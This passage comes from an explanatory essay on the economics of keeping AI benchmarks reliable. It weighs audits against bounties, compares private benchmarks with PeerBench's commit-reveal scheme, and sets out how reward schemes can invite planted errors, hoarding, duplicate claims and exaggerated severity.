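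The audit looks best to the specialist because the sponsor takes the risk that it finds nothing. Half of all audits do, so the sponsor pays an average of $8,000 for each flaw found. An exploit bounty would have to pay $10,700, but two hunters have a 75% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 50% for a single auditor. A sponsor that already knows a good auditor would probably do better with an audit contract, but one that does not know whom to trust may prefer the bounty, paying more for proof that a flaw exists.

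The penalty share pays well on average but is almost useless as a regular income, because 99 searches in 100 earn nothing and a successful case could take years. It suits an employee who has come across evidence of deception at work and so doesn't have to pay for a search.

### Keeping questions secret instead

A benchmark's makers can also prevent some gaming without paying people to find flaws, by keeping the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds secret, but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

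Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the exam is fair without seeing upcoming questions. By contrast, Scale AI keeps the data for its SEAL leaderboards secret and describes the tasks only in broad categories, so outsiders have to trust the company. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that runs a benchmark and also sells services to developers may shape the test to suit its clients.

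Test questions are harder to keep secret from AI developers than from students. To test a model that runs on a developer's computers, an evaluator has to send it the questions, and the developer could store them and train the next model on them. Secrecy therefore protects a test less each time the test is used.

Uncertainty about scoring can also discourage gaming. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model by Ederer and others in which the evaluator announces two possible ways of weighting the results and later picks one at random, so a cautious developer has to work on everything that might count. In that model, this can work better than any fully open scheme when the developer knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

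But a secret test may not measure what its public description suggests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates a market in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 months. The researchers compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched most closely. They then replaced public benchmarks with secret ones that weighted the underlying abilities somewhat differently. In the runs where language models made the developers' decisions, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and grew on the three that tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

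For example, suppose a medical test should give 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning should then score 60.5 overall. If the secret questions instead weight the two equally, the same model scores 65, although it is no more useful to doctors.

The simulation cannot show which real benchmarks have this problem, because the researchers chose how the secret tests differed from the public ones. When they gave both the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the version with simple rules instead of language models, more than 90% of the effect came directly from the changed weights, and very little from how developers responded. The narrower conclusion is that makers of a secret test need evidence that its questions match its description.

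Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes, which is probably one reason FrontierMath's errors lasted so long. Maintainers could pay a few outside experts to inspect the secret questions under confidentiality agreements. They could also publish old questions after replacing them and offer a bounty for errors. Corrections to the old scores would come late, but repeated mistakes would show that the process for writing questions needed to change.

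### PeerBench, secrecy with a deadline

Wohnig and colleagues designed PeerBench to keep questions secret only while they are in use. Many independent validators write their own tests, and each publishes a hash of the test before running it so that nobody can change the questions later to favour a model. The validator then questions the models and publishes hashes of their answers.

A public source of random numbers then selects some of the questions, and the validator must reveal them so that others can check and rerun them. If a validator falsified the results on 5 of 100 questions and had to reveal 20, there would be a 68% chance of revealing at least one false result. At the end of the round, which might last a month, all the questions become public and nobody uses them again. Only models released before the validators wrote the tests can take part.

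Validators also put up a deposit that they lose for misconduct. Like a bounty hunter's deposit, it has to deter careless work, but it also has to deter bribery. Suppose there are 50 validators whose tests count equally, and one leaks its questions to a developer whose model then scores 100 on that test instead of 60. The model's overall score rises by 0.8 points. In the earlier example, each point was worth $0.2 million in sales, so the developer could pay a bribe of up to $160,000. If the other validators detect half of all leaks, deterring the validator through financial risk alone would require a potential loss of more than $320,000, a sum few academics could put up.

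The reputation system could also discourage people from pointing out errors. Validators review each other's tests, and their reputation as reviewers rises when their ratings are close to the final result. A reviewer who is the only one to notice a serious mistake may therefore lose reputation for rating the test accurately. An appeals process could reduce this risk by raising the reputation of reviewers whose objections later prove correct.

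PeerBench is a prototype. Wohnig and colleagues have not yet settled how to combine scores from very different tests while resisting collusion, how to reuse good questions, or how to score models that appear mid-round. Writing new tests every month would also be expensive, especially in subjects where a good question takes an expert days to write.

### When rewards create new problems

Someone who writes benchmark questions could plant an error and have a friend collect the bounty for reporting it. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety barred their own employees, contractors and affiliates from claiming rewards, but this cannot prevent secret deals with outsiders. Maintainers could withhold part of the writer's fee for a year and cancel it if someone finds a serious error. If the writer would lose $250 and the bounty is $200, the pair would lose $50 by cheating. The bounty must therefore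 be smaller than the withheld fee, so this works best for small errors. Repair budgets give maintainers a similar incentive, which the sponsor could reduce by refusing to pay them to fix flaws they had introduced since the last audit.

Rewards can attract faulty questions even when nobody cheats. Humanity's Last Exam paid for questions that models got wrong, and a model appears to fail a question if it answers correctly but the answer key is wrong. The organisers started with more than 70,000 trial questions and sent 13,000 to human experts. If only 2% of the original questions had wrong answer keys, models would appear to fail nearly all of those 1,400, and about 11% of the questions that reached the experts would be faulty. A safer scheme would pay for difficult questions only after a second expert had solved them independently.

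Finders may also hoard flaws, hoping that the reward will rise as a benchmark becomes famous. Ethereum discourages this late in the testing of a planned software upgrade by paying more for earlier reports. The maximum reward is twice the usual amount for flaws reported between the upgrades of two test networks, Sepolia and Hoodi, and 1.5 times the usual amount from then until a week before the scheduled upgrade of the main network. Because the multiplier depends on the date of the report, someone who finds a $10,000 bug soon after the Sepolia upgrade can get up to $20,000 by reporting it at once, but at most $15,000 by waiting until after the Hoodi upgrade. A benchmark could similarly pay most before its release, when repairs are easiest.

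Duplicate reports are harder to handle fairly. If only the first reporter gets a reward, hunters rush and many do useful work unpaid. If every reporter gets one, friends can share a discovery or one person can report it under several names. Immunefi's *Attackathon*, a contest to find bugs in the blockchain network Fuel, accepts duplicates but limits the total prize money. The pool is $100,000 if the worst bug is minor and rises to $1 million if hunters find at least three critical ones. This caps the sponsor's costs, but a cheat can still take money from honest hunters. If $5,000 is split equally among ten reports, one from an honest finder and nine from a cheat using different identities, the honest finder gets $500. To prevent this, the sponsor would need to verify identities before paying.

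A pool that grows with bug severity also gives all the hunters a reason to exaggerate it. In the Fuel contest, reclassifying a single bug from high to critical would raise the pool from $500,000 to $800,000. Someone other than the hunters and the sponsor should therefore decide how serious a bug is.

Rewards for trivial findings can use up a budget without making the test much more accurate. A sponsor could pay by the number of points a flaw adds to a typical score, and count 500 tasks with the same faulty grader as one flaw. It could also run the public auditing tools itself before opening the bounty. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has taken a similar approach and wants its rewards to go to new research, not to work that repeats what open-source tools or its own checks already find (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026). A benchmark sponsor would have to publish the flaws it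 already knows about so that bounty hunters could tell which discoveries would still earn a reward.
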